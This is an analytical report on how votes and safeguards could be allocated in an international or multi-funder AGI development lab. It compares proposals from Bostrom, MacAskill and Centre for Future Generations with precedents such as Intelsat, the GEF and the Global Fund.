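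In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a version between these extremes. Each country holds a cryptographic key and uses it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. He suggests setting the minimum so that any two-thirds of the countries could halt the machines. With nine countries, the minimum would be four messages, so the machines would stop if six countries stopped sending them but keep running if only five did.

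Choosing *N* is like choosing a voting threshold, except that the result takes effect without anyone having to obey it. Because the project shuts down by default, a cyberattack that blocked six countries' messages would stop it just as a deliberate decision would. Countries could also use the switches as leverage in unrelated disputes.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. MacAskill would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each of the nine founding members a part. Six members would have to agree to unlock them, so the US would need five partners, and the other eight could do it without the US.

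The switches and the divided weights both protect a stored model better than one in use. Once six founders have unlocked a model for use, working copies must run on chips, half of which are in the US. A government could send soldiers into a data centre on its territory and try to copy the weights or disconnect the switch before the others reacted. But if half the data centres are abroad, the US would lose a lot by trying, and Bostrom notes that other governments could seize the machines on their own territory as a last resort. MacAskill's draft treaty includes neither device, so governments that signed it as written would have only the weighted votes.

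### Why accept a US majority?

MacAskill thinks the US is likely to dominate AI anyway, whether through private companies or a national project, and he doubts that it would join a body in which it could be outvoted on every decision. A US majority would make the plan feasible and allow quick decisions, while the two-thirds rule is meant to constrain the US on the most important ones. He also thinks a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will fear the others and demand checks.

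MacAskill suggests that the other democracies agree among themselves first and then negotiate with the US as a group. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, close their markets, or start their own project. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and that losing the race would leave them powerless.

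He also says the threats may not need to be very credible, since the US would be giving up so little. That helps explain why the US might sign, but it also suggests that the treaty wouldn't restrain it much. He lists the chance to "entrench its dominance in AI" as a reason for the US to join, but countries outside the founding group might see that dominance as a reason to stay away. He accepts that such a small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

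The promise of renegotiation may not help them much either. The treaty would be interim, and a permanent one would have to replace it within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever came first. The US made a similar promise at Intelsat, but both sides then expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Five years after AGI, the lead of whoever controls it might be larger than ever. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI, and so when the five-year period began. Appointing the committee isn't on the list of major decisions, so the US could choose its members.

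The other eight founders might still do better inside the project than outside. If the US would otherwise build AGI alone, joining would give them a share of the profits, data centres on their soil and perhaps a veto. If the realistic alternative is several competing companies under strong regulation, the case for joining is weaker, because the treaty would replace those companies with one project that the US controls. MacAskill leans towards the international project but isn't confident, because he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power.

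*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for stopping dangerous AI development, would instead give the US and China equal voting power. The treaty's top council would start with these two members and could take proactive decisions only if both agreed. The amount of money each country contributed wouldn't affect its vote.

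### Selling votes to the world

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would share ownership of AGI development by selling shares instead of by treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI, list on a stock exchange and encourage foreigners to buy their shares, including governments and rivals such as China. The host government, probably the US, would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

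His example is a single company with three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes. Anyone in the world might be able to buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, and the founders and other key parties could receive 1,000-vote shares. He would also like nonprofits with a duty to all of humanity to own a significant portion of the company.

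Bostrom's argument rests on property rights. Courts, stock exchanges and company law have long records, while a new treaty body would be untested. Investors in many countries, including politicians and business leaders, would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Private money could pay for most of the work, and governments wouldn't have to agree on anything before it began.

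He also argues that the model is fairer than a US government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

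The comparison is better evidence about profits than about control. With Bostrom's illustrative classes, a company could have a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares. Each class would have a billion votes, so the owners of about 0.1% of the shares would have half of the votes. Bostrom says that ideally profits and votes would both be widely spread, but his model allows one without the other. He suggests that a limit such as 20% might apply to the shares held by any one foreign country, but this would do little to limit anyone's votes and wouldn't apply to Americans.

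Anthropic's listing lets the public buy shares, but the founders keep a majority of the general vote. In 2025 Bostrom described the existing AI industry as a rough approximation of his model. The industry has since moved closer to that model on ownership but not on voting.

People without savings would have little say in the lab. Bostrom replies that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives, and that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for them. Pooling votes this way can also concentrate control. Bostrom cites research finding that three American fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes in the country's 500 largest listed companies.

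The US government would also have powers that no shareholder has. It can block foreign investors from buying even a large minority stake, limit their voting rights and force companies to put government orders first, so foreign shareholders would keep their votes only as long as it allowed. Bostrom suggests protecting them with pledges, treaties, data centres abroad and the shutdown keys. Profits would also be taxable mainly in the US, which he accepts would make an Intelsat-style body more attractive to other countries. Such a body might also seem more legitimate to them than a foreign company, because governments would have created it.

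### Private money without votes

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative campaigns for a new intergovernmental organisation. Its *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a consortium that member states would run democratically. The consortium would raise at least $15 billion, mostly as project finance, which investors provide in return for the project's future income. Non-voting shares would limit the investors' influence. AI companies that contributed staff and technology would get a share of the revenue.

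The plan gives governments the final say and could draw on more money than public budgets provide. A large new investor would also gain no votes, because its shares would be non-voting. But investors would have to keep paying. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative estimates that the $15 billion would have to grow five- to tenfold every year to keep the lab at the frontier. Even at fivefold growth, the lab would need $75 billion in the second year and $375 billion in the third. A lab that depends on raising such sums every year would find it hard to refuse its main investors, even if their shares carry no votes.

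The fact sheet also undercuts the principle by offering early investors "decision-making influence" as well as economic advantages. The initiative was then looking for between $50,000 and $300,000 to get started.

The first seven states and AI labs to join would get extra money and extra say in decisions for a limited time. This is reasonable because the first members take the biggest risk, and nobody else may join until they do. But they would then have a reason to hold on to their privileges. Suppose seven states get two votes each, and 20 more states later join with one vote each. The first seven would have 14 of the 34 votes, or 41%. If ending their privileges took a two-thirds vote, they could block it indefinitely. A fixed end date in the founding treaty would solve this if the early members couldn't extend it.

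In 2024 the initiative reported talks with the UN missions of four African and South American states and with three leading AI labs, but didn't name any state or lab that had joined.

### A board of governments with expert advisers

The best-known plans for a public lab in Europe go by the name "CERN for AI". *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that people who use the label rarely say which of several very different plans they mean. Some want a single project that merges all the frontier labs and pauses the race between them, some want a new lab that builds European models, and some want a research centre for safety. Miles Brundage sets out his own version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* and lists several points he leaves open, including how big and small decisions would be made. *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business,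 argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the real CERN, which concentrates people, money and equipment in one place.

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the most detailed description of how voting would work in such a lab. It proposes a Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each member country and perhaps a European Commission representative to break ties. Part of each country's voting power would depend on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would hire and fire the executive director and approve plans to scale up or release models, but leave daily work to the staff.

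CFG doesn't specify what share of the votes would depend on funding, but that share affects whether a few large funders could block decisions. Suppose 33 countries join and three of them supply half of the money. If all votes were allocated by funding, those three would together have 50% and could block any decision that requires a two-thirds majority. If half of the votes were divided equally among the countries and half were allocated by funding, the three would have about 29.5% and would need one or two more countries to block such a decision.

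Two boards of independent experts would report to the governments. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the organisation's strategy, publish parts of its findings and propose changes to the governance rules as AI grows more capable. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding research programmes and releasing models, and check that the lab followed its safety rules. The governments would choose the first members of both boards. After that, members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval.

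Neither board could stop a release. The experts could make a bad decision embarrassing, especially if they published their audits, but the governments could outvote them and would control who replaces them. The boards would therefore have less power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model. CFG accepts this because it wants the people who make the decisions to answer to the public. It prefers openly political representatives to a board that looks neutral but lets governments influence it covertly.

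Companies could advise but not vote. They could still put money into the lab at the start, or fund particular programmes in return for some of the intellectual property. That would give them some say over what the lab works on, as earmarked grants do elsewhere.

The founders would include the EU countries, their close neighbours, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Strategic decisions, such as admitting new kinds of members, could need a supermajority of both the full membership and the founders. This would stop newcomers from changing the lab's purpose, but also let a minority of founders resist changes long after they had stopped being the main funders.

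The lab's legal form could also leave founders from outside the EU with less secure rights. CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking, the same form as EuroHPC, partly because EuroHPC started work only 10 months after the Commission proposed it. As at EuroHPC, only EU governments could amend the regulation that set up the lab, so the UK, Switzerland and Canada could have founders' rights in the lab but no vote on an amendment that removed those rights. A treaty would protect these countries better, but CFG thinks negotiating one would take too long.

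### Slow decisions and high costs

Bostrom thinks a "CERN for AGI" would be slow to set up and might not keep pace with a company. Having staff from many countries would make it harder to prevent theft of models or research. Existing AI companies would have reasons to oppose it, and it would need huge sums from governments. It also wouldn't stop anyone else from building AGI unless every capable country agreed to give up its own projects. The same is true of an Intelsat-style body, which is why MacAskill's proposal includes a ban on outside training.

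MacAskill's simple majority lets one government decide quickly, which benefits only people who trust that government. CFG tries to save time by keeping governments out of daily decisions. But both plans would be slowest when a model was most dangerous, because releasing a powerful model would require a decision by the governments in CFG's plan and a two-thirds vote in MacAskill's. Delay could be useful before a release, but harmful if withdrawing a dangerous model took the same majority.

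Cost may be the bigger obstacle. *CERN for AI* (2024), CFG's first report on the idea, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated that a lab able to compete with the leading companies by 2026 would need €30–35 billion over three years. MacAskill's $1 trillion training run would cost about 30 times as much as the whole lab. The report recommends that Europe pursue several neglected ways of making AI trustworthy instead of copying the American companies. This is a sensible use of a smaller budget, but the votes in such a lab might not control any frontier model. The report also left the question of how governments would be represented for later.

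*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the lab governments might really build, a new one several generations behind the leaders, would do little for safety. Merging the leading labs and combining that with a pause would help, in its view, but won't happen. It instead proposes a treaty with agreed limits on dangerous AI, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. This assumes that safety needs enforcement more than research, so someone who thinks the research is missing could still want the lab.

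### A lab without the US or China

Several recent proposals avoid American dominance by leaving the US out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls on "bridge powers", medium-sized economies with strong research, to build frontier AI together. They would share the most expensive early stage of training, then specialise in reliable AI for industries where mistakes are unacceptable. The Paris Peace Forum, presenting the same blueprint, counts more than €20 billion of planned European computing and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the US and China. It warns that the chance to catch up is shrinking as training costs rise. The University of Oxford adds that such a project would give its members a say when governments set rules for frontier AI.

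Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, describes a coalition of middle powers that would have to fund the lab with government money, because their capital markets are too shallow and no country could afford it alone. He presents the essay as both a plan and a possible demonstration that the plan would never work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) is more cautious, and argues that middle powers can't match the US or China at every level of AI, from chips to applications. It says they shouldn't try to become self-sufficient, but need enough capacity to keep a choice of suppliers.

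France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch the European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes it as the best-funded nonprofit AI effort in the world, but lists agile governance among the things its founders still had to get right.

If the eight founders other than the US in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI built a lab of middle powers by themselves, and weighted votes by the size of their economies, Germany would have about 24% of the votes, Japan 21%, the UK 19% and the other five 36% between them. No country could pass or block a two-thirds decision alone, but any two of the largest three could block one. In Intelsat for AGI, the same eight countries would have 15% of the votes between them. In their own lab, however, they would have to provide all the money, and any of the three largest could threaten to leave with around a fifth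 of the budget.

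## Which safeguards have been proposed, and how well do they work?

Safeguards matter most when one funder already has a majority of the votes, though no government would start with one in a lab of middle powers. Suppose four funders have put a total of $100 million into a lab and hold 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes, in proportion to their contributions. Under a simple majority rule, the largest funder decides every vote, and the other three have no power although they supplied $45 million.

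A charter can change how the lab counts votes, or it can keep certain decisions away from whoever has the most votes. The table shows how the usual changes in counting would affect these four funders. The last column lists each funder's power on the Banzhaf index, from the largest funder to the smallest.

| Rule | Largest funder's votes | Can it pass a motion alone? | Can it block one alone? | Power of the four funders |
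|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 55 of 100 | Yes | Yes | 100%, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cap of 40 votes, excess void | 40 of 85 | No | No | 50%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% |
| Basic votes, 5% of the total | 53.5 of 100 | Yes | Yes | 100%, 0, 0, 0 |
| Basic votes, 25% of the total | 47.5 of 100 | No | No | 50%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% |
| Two-thirds of the votes | 55 of 100 | No | Yes | 60%, 20%, 20%, 0 |
| 60% of members and half the money | 55 of 100 | No | Yes | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |

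### Capping the largest funder

With a cap of 40 votes, the largest funder needs one ally to pass a motion, and the other three can outvote it by 45 to 40. A cap of 45 would tie the two sides, letting the largest funder block any motion. Since 40 votes out of 85 is 47%, a lab that wants nobody to cast more than 40% of the votes would have to cut the largest funder to 30 votes out of 75. Intelsat, the satellite organization, shared the excess votes equally among its other governors instead of cancelling them. Here that would produce a 40/25/20/15 split, with the same distribution of power as the 40-vote cap.

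A funder can get around a cap by splitting its contribution with a subsidiary. If it paid $30 million directly and $25 million through the subsidiary, both would be under the cap, and together they would have a majority again. A charter can treat a company and its subsidiaries as one member. A rule that covers two governments that always vote together is much harder to write.

Caps can also reduce a lab's funding. Under a strict 40% cap, the largest funder gets the same share of the votes for $30 million as for $55 million, so it may give only $30 million. Intelsat avoided this problem because it billed members according to their use of its satellites. A lab could do the same only if its funders were also its customers.

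Some regional development banks cap the combined votes of a group of funders. Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, reports that the African Development Bank fixes its regional members' share of the votes at 60%, leaving outside donors 40% however much they pay. Jakobeit, who wrote the paper for Germany's development ministry, saw no sign that such rules had weakened the banks' finances. But those banks get back most of the money they lend, while a lab's funders may not get their money back.

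### Giving every member some votes

Basic votes have to make up a large part of the total before they change anything in this lab. At 5%, each of the four funders gets 1.25 points, and the largest still has a majority. At 25%, each gets 6.25 points, and the largest drops to 47.5%. If basic votes are a fraction *b* of the total, a funder that supplied a fraction *a* of the money to a lab with *n* members has this fraction of the votes:

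a(1 − b) + b/n

For the largest funder that is 0.55 − 0.30*b*, which falls below a half when *b* is more than a sixth.

Basic votes in existing institutions are much smaller. The IMF's are about 5.5% of the total, which helps small countries a little but would do nothing to check a member with 55% of the votes. Germany wanted the World Bank to restore its basic votes to their original weight, which, according to Jakobeit, was expected to raise the combined share of 149 developing countries from 40% to 43%.

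Basic votes also give a large funder a reason to recruit allies as members. If basic votes make up 25% of the total and the largest funder persuades a friendly government to join for a token payment, the five members each get 5 percentage points from basic votes, and the two allies together hold 51.25% of all votes. The protection therefore depends on the rule for admitting new members.

### Raising the threshold

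A two-thirds rule is supposed to protect small funders, but it can leave the smallest one with no power. If four funders hold 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes, the largest can pass a motion with the support of either the 20% or the 15% funder. The 10% funder's support would bring it only to 65%, just short of two-thirds, and isn't needed if either of the others joins.

The rule also gives the largest funder a veto, as the 85% thresholds at the IMF and the World Bank have done for the United States. The protection weakens as the largest funder pays more. If votes follow total contributions, another $35 million from that funder would bring its total to $90 million out of $135 million, exactly two-thirds.

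A lab can remove the largest funder's veto by adding another way to pass a motion, as Intelsat did. Suppose a motion passes with either two-thirds of the votes or the support of any three of the four funders. The three smaller funders can then act without the largest, and the funders have about 42%, 25%, 25% and 8% of the power, from largest to smallest. Few large funders would accept this rule for the budget, but they might accept it for commissioning a safety inspection.

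### Counting members as well as money

Under a double majority of 60% of members and half the money, a motion needs three of the four funders. One of them must be the largest, because the other three have contributed only 45% of the money. The largest funder therefore needs two partners, and any two of the smaller funders can block it. It keeps its veto as long as it has contributed more than the other three combined. If they added $10 million between them and it added nothing, they would have half the money and could pass motions without it.

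The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, has had a double-majority voting rule since 1994. The fund began in 1991 as a three-year pilot that the World Bank dominated. Rich countries wanted weighted votes, as at the World Bank, and developing countries wanted equal votes, as at the UN. Jakobeit explains that neither side could prevail, because the rich countries had the money but the fund couldn't protect forests and wildlife in poorer countries without those countries' cooperation.

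The Council that runs the fund must first seek consensus. If that fails, any Council member can demand a formal vote under the rules of procedure (GEF, 2024). To pass, the motion needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have supplied 60% of the contributions. In 2009 the fund had 177 members, so 107 had to agree. Contributions count cumulatively, so a donor keeps the votes from past payments even if it stops paying. Members can't vote until the meeting after the one at which they receive the written motion. The Council normally meets twice a year, so forcing a vote takes about six months.

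*Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009) found that, as of August 2009, the Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) had never held a formal vote. In December 2025, the GEF still described the Council as deciding by consensus (GEF, 2025). The voting rules still matter because members keep a rough count of how a vote would go, so a consensus has to satisfy both donors and recipients.

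However, donors have more influence through funding talks than through their votes. Every four years they negotiate how much to pay and what the money is for. In Pérez del Castillo's interviews, which covered nearly all the Council members, 74% thought these talks largely determined the priorities the Council later adopted. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018) found that donors still had a larger say in the talks than representatives of the environmental treaties the fund serves. Of the people who answered its survey question on governance, 73% called the fund effectively governed, although only about a third of those invited took part in the survey. The double majority seems to have reassured both sides about the money already in the fund, but it doesn't apply to the talks over the next payment.

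A rich member can also try to buy the votes it needs when each member's vote counts equally. Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* describes such deals as common and largely unregulated. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59% while the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A lab's largest funder could offer two small funders extra computing time, which might cost it much less than the decision is worth.

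Jakobeit proposed a two-year trial of double majorities at the World Bank for decisions on projects and staff. Finance and strategy would have stayed under the old rules, to protect the credit rating that lets the Bank borrow cheaply. Other governments were lukewarm. According to Forethought, the Bank still normally decides by a majority of weighted votes.

### Two groups that must both agree

The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives each board member one vote, regardless of how much money they contribute. Under its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022), donors hold ten seats, including one for a company representative and one for a private foundation. Developing countries, NGOs and people living with the diseases hold the other ten. A motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group, so if everyone attends, four members of either group can block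 it.

The Global Fund's board rarely resorted to formal votes, according to its statement about one that had gone badly (Global Fund, 2006). Rivers, in *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director*, describes more than twenty hours of discussion over four days. Michel Kazatchkine of France had the support of nearly all the donors and about half the recipients, while Michel Sidibé of Mali had nearly all the recipients and about half the donors. Each had the support of over two-thirds of the whole board, but neither had two-thirds of both groups. The board began a new search, and Associated Press' *French ambassador to lead fund fighting AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria* (2007) reported Kazatchkine's election the following February. The previous director had agreed to stay until March, so the deadlock caused only a delay of about three months and some embarrassment.

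Rivers's *A Board in Search of a Chair* describes another failure, in which the board couldn't elect a chair. Aidspan, the watchdog that published both accounts, nevertheless defended the rule and called the 2006 failure the result of one of the Fund's greatest strengths. The Global Fund has since adopted a procedure in which members rank the candidates, drop the lowest in each round, and then hold a yes-or-no vote on the last one left. That vote still needs two-thirds of both groups. The procedure worked in 2017, but a determined group could still reject the winner.

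When the Fund makes a decision without a meeting, a motion normally passes unless four members of one group object. A motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of *each* group object, so one group can stop the Fund from spending but can't force it to spend. An AI lab could apply the same rule to model releases, so that one group could delay a model but releasing it would take both groups.

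Fixed voting groups make it hard to admit new funders. An extra donor seat would have upset the balance on the Global Fund's board, so the board gave newer public donors one shared non-voting seat, open to those that have each pledged at least $10 million. Aidspan reported this as an interim measure, but the seat is still in the 2022 bylaws. The founding framework of GCERF, a fund for work against violent extremism, suggested two groups like the Global Fund's. GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015) records that its secretariat then proposed a simple majority of the whole board instead, "for the sake of simplicity".

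In the four-funder lab, the second group could be universities, hospitals and others who use its models. If votes in the funders' group still depended on how much each funder gave, the largest funder would keep its veto but could not pass anything without the users' support. If each funder had one vote, the largest would also lose its veto. It could still influence the users by giving them grants, so it matters who chooses the users' representatives.

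### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets members buy any number of votes on a motion, at a price equal to the square of that number. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. In *Voting Squared* (2015), Posner and Weyl argue that it deals with the tyranny of the majority better than supermajorities or weighted votes do, because it takes account of how much each voter cares.

Under quadratic voting, buying one more vote when you already have *v* costs about 2*v*, so a member keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth. If all members have the same chance of changing the result, each buys votes in proportion to what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose a motion would bring the lab's largest funder $10 million and cost each of the three others $6 million. It would pass by simple majority if the largest funder held most of the weighted votes. Under quadratic voting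 it would lose by 18 to 10, which is the right result because the motion would leave the group $8 million worse off.

That assumption is unsafe with only four funders, because each can guess what the others will do. The currency is also a problem. If the lab gave the funders 55, 20, 15 and 10 tokens, in proportion to their contributions, and each spent all its tokens on one motion, each would cast votes equal to the square root of its tokens. The largest funder would have about 39% of the votes, almost the same as under a 40% cap. But if it split its tokens among three affiliates, they would outvote the other funders by about 12.8 to 11.5. Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* names collusion as the main worry about quadratic voting.

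Posner and Sykes recommend quadratic voting for international organisations in theory, but concede that it may be too unusual to be adopted soon. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried it to rank spending bills, giving each member 100 tokens. That vote only advised on priorities among colleagues, which is very different from a contested vote over a lab's largest model.

### Separating votes from money

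Most of these safeguards give the largest funder fewer votes than its money would otherwise buy, and large funders have objected. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) warns that large states may participate less or try to undo a group's decisions behind the scenes. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which limited American payments to a fifth of the UN's budget unless members got budget votes in proportion to their contributions. The General Assembly kept equal votes but agreed in 1986 to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the largest contributors something close to a veto.

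Non-voting capital is more transparent, because the investor knows from the start that it is buying only a financial return. If the largest funder's $55 million carried no votes, the others would have 20, 15 and 10 of the remaining 45 votes. Any two could pass a motion, so each would have a third of the voting power. Investors do accept such terms, as when Snap raised $3.4 billion in 2017 by selling non-voting shares to the public. But an investor can still gain influence by paying in instalments and attaching conditions to each one, as SoftBank did with OpenAI. A lab that caps profits or may delay its best product will also find non-voting shares harder to sell than Snap did.

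A special share gives one body a right that new funding can't dilute. OpenAI's Class N shares and Anthropic's Class T share carry the right to appoint directors. In the four-funder lab, a charity might hold a share that lets it block a sale of the lab or a change in its purpose. The largest funder would still win every ordinary vote and could deny the safety team funding without asking the charity. European courts limit governments' use of such shares. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain's special share in the airport company BAA broke the rules on free movement of capital. A government that wanted one in a lab would need a good justification, such as public security.

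Under steward-ownership, people committed to the company's purpose hold the votes and can't sell them for profit, while the profits go back into the company or to a good cause. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the German engineering company Bosch but has no votes, and a separate trust with almost no equity holds 93% of the votes. In 2022 the family behind the clothing company Patagonia put all of its voting shares, about 2% of the total, into a purpose trust and gave the other shares to a nonprofit.

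The long-run evidence on foundation-owned companies is fairly good. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer than other Danish companies. Foundations also use their power. In October 2025 the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, with about 28% of the equity and 77% of the votes, forced out the chair and six other directors. But that dispute was about how to revive the business, a goal the foundation broadly shared with investors. Most of these companies also funded their growth from their own profits over decades, whereas a frontier lab has to raise billions before it earns any. Managers can also capture stewards who choose their own successors.

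### Term limits and expiry dates

The GEF's chief executive can serve at most two four-year terms. At the Global Fund, the donor and recipient groups swap the posts of chair and vice-chair every three years. Rules like these stop one person from becoming entrenched, but they do little to limit a funder with 55% of the votes, which can replace one loyal director with another. Short renewable terms can even strengthen the funder's control, because directors who want another term have to please it. The European Central Bank removes that incentive by giving its executive board members a single eight-year term. Frequent turnover also means that permanent staff come to know far more than the people supervising them.

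One proposed safeguard is to put an expiry date on special voting rights. A lab could let its largest funder keep 55% of the votes for five years and then cap its share. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American shareholders, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. The pilot phase of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) shows that a deadline can work. The fund's first arrangement had a fixed term, and its relationship with two new UN environmental treaties would become permanent only if it reformed, so the World Bank and the donors had to bargain.

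A charter that sets a deadline for agreeing new voting rules must say what happens if the members miss it. If the old rules continue, the funder they favour gains whenever negotiations fail. That funder must not be able to extend the deadline with its own votes. A deadline may also discourage a founder or early investor who expects to lose control just as the lab succeeds.

### Separate directors and outside enforcers

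A foundation can hold special shares and still fail to supervise a company if the same people run both. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. American tax law normally limits a private foundation to about 20% of a company's voting shares, but since 2018 it has allowed one to own an entire company under certain conditions. One is that most of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the company. This rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's Foundation, which would need six separate directors to meet it and has two, but a lab could adopt the same standard. Separate directors know less about the company, so they also need their own staff and a right to its documents.

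Someone outside the organisation may need to enforce the rules when the insiders all agree to break them. State attorneys general do this for American charities, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control. The Global Fund is a Swiss foundation, so it can't dissolve without the consent of a federal supervisor.

A government official who enforces an organisation's mission may have other motives. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's Attorney General, then running for governor, obtained a court order against the sale because of the harm to the local community, and the trustees abandoned it. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The sale might have benefited the schoolchildren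 the trust supports, although people who think a public mission should outweigh the share price may find the case encouraging. Enforcers also depend on the organisation for information, and a government that funds a lab can hardly supervise it neutrally. The draft plans for an international lab include shutdown switches that would avoid the need for a court, but nobody has tested them against an unwilling host government.

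### Who can change the rules

If the four-funder lab could amend its charter by a simple majority of the original votes, the largest funder could abolish the cap at the next meeting. Counting amendment votes under the cap helps, but the largest funder would then need only one ally, who may be easy to win over. Requiring approval from three of the four funders as well as two-thirds of the money is safer, because the largest funder then needs two allies however much money it puts in. The drawback is that the largest funder can veto any change, including one that would reduce its own power.

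| Body | Who can change the rules | Who can block a change | Outside enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEF | All member governments by consensus, then three international agencies | Any government or any of the agencies | None |
| Global Fund | Two-thirds of each board group | Four of the ten members in either group | Swiss foundation supervisor |
| World Bank | Three-fifths of members with 85% of the votes | The US alone | None |
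| EuroHPC | The Council of the EU, on the Commission's proposal | The Commission, or enough EU governments | EU courts |
| OpenAI, for the special shares | The company, with the Foundation's consent | The Foundation | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |

The GEF's assembly approved several amendments to its founding document in 2014 (UNDP, 2014), although its amendment rule looks the most likely to cause deadlock. Amendments need consensus in an assembly of all the members, and then the UN's development and environment programmes and the World Bank must adopt them. The chief executive's term has also grown from three years to four since 2009. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) contains a draft decision to approve further changes by consensus. Consensus requires only that nobody objects, which is easier to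 achieve when an amendment doesn't move power from one side to the other. The GEF's record is therefore weak evidence of whether its members could agree to change the double majority itself.

Members who can't block a change may still be able to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those with weighted or majority voting than in those that require unanimity. They suggest that weak states want a free exit as insurance against later changes in policy. Leaving a lab would protect the 10% funder less, because its money has already gone into chips and salaries. The funder would need a right to take something with it, such as its unspent contribution or the computing time it has paid for.
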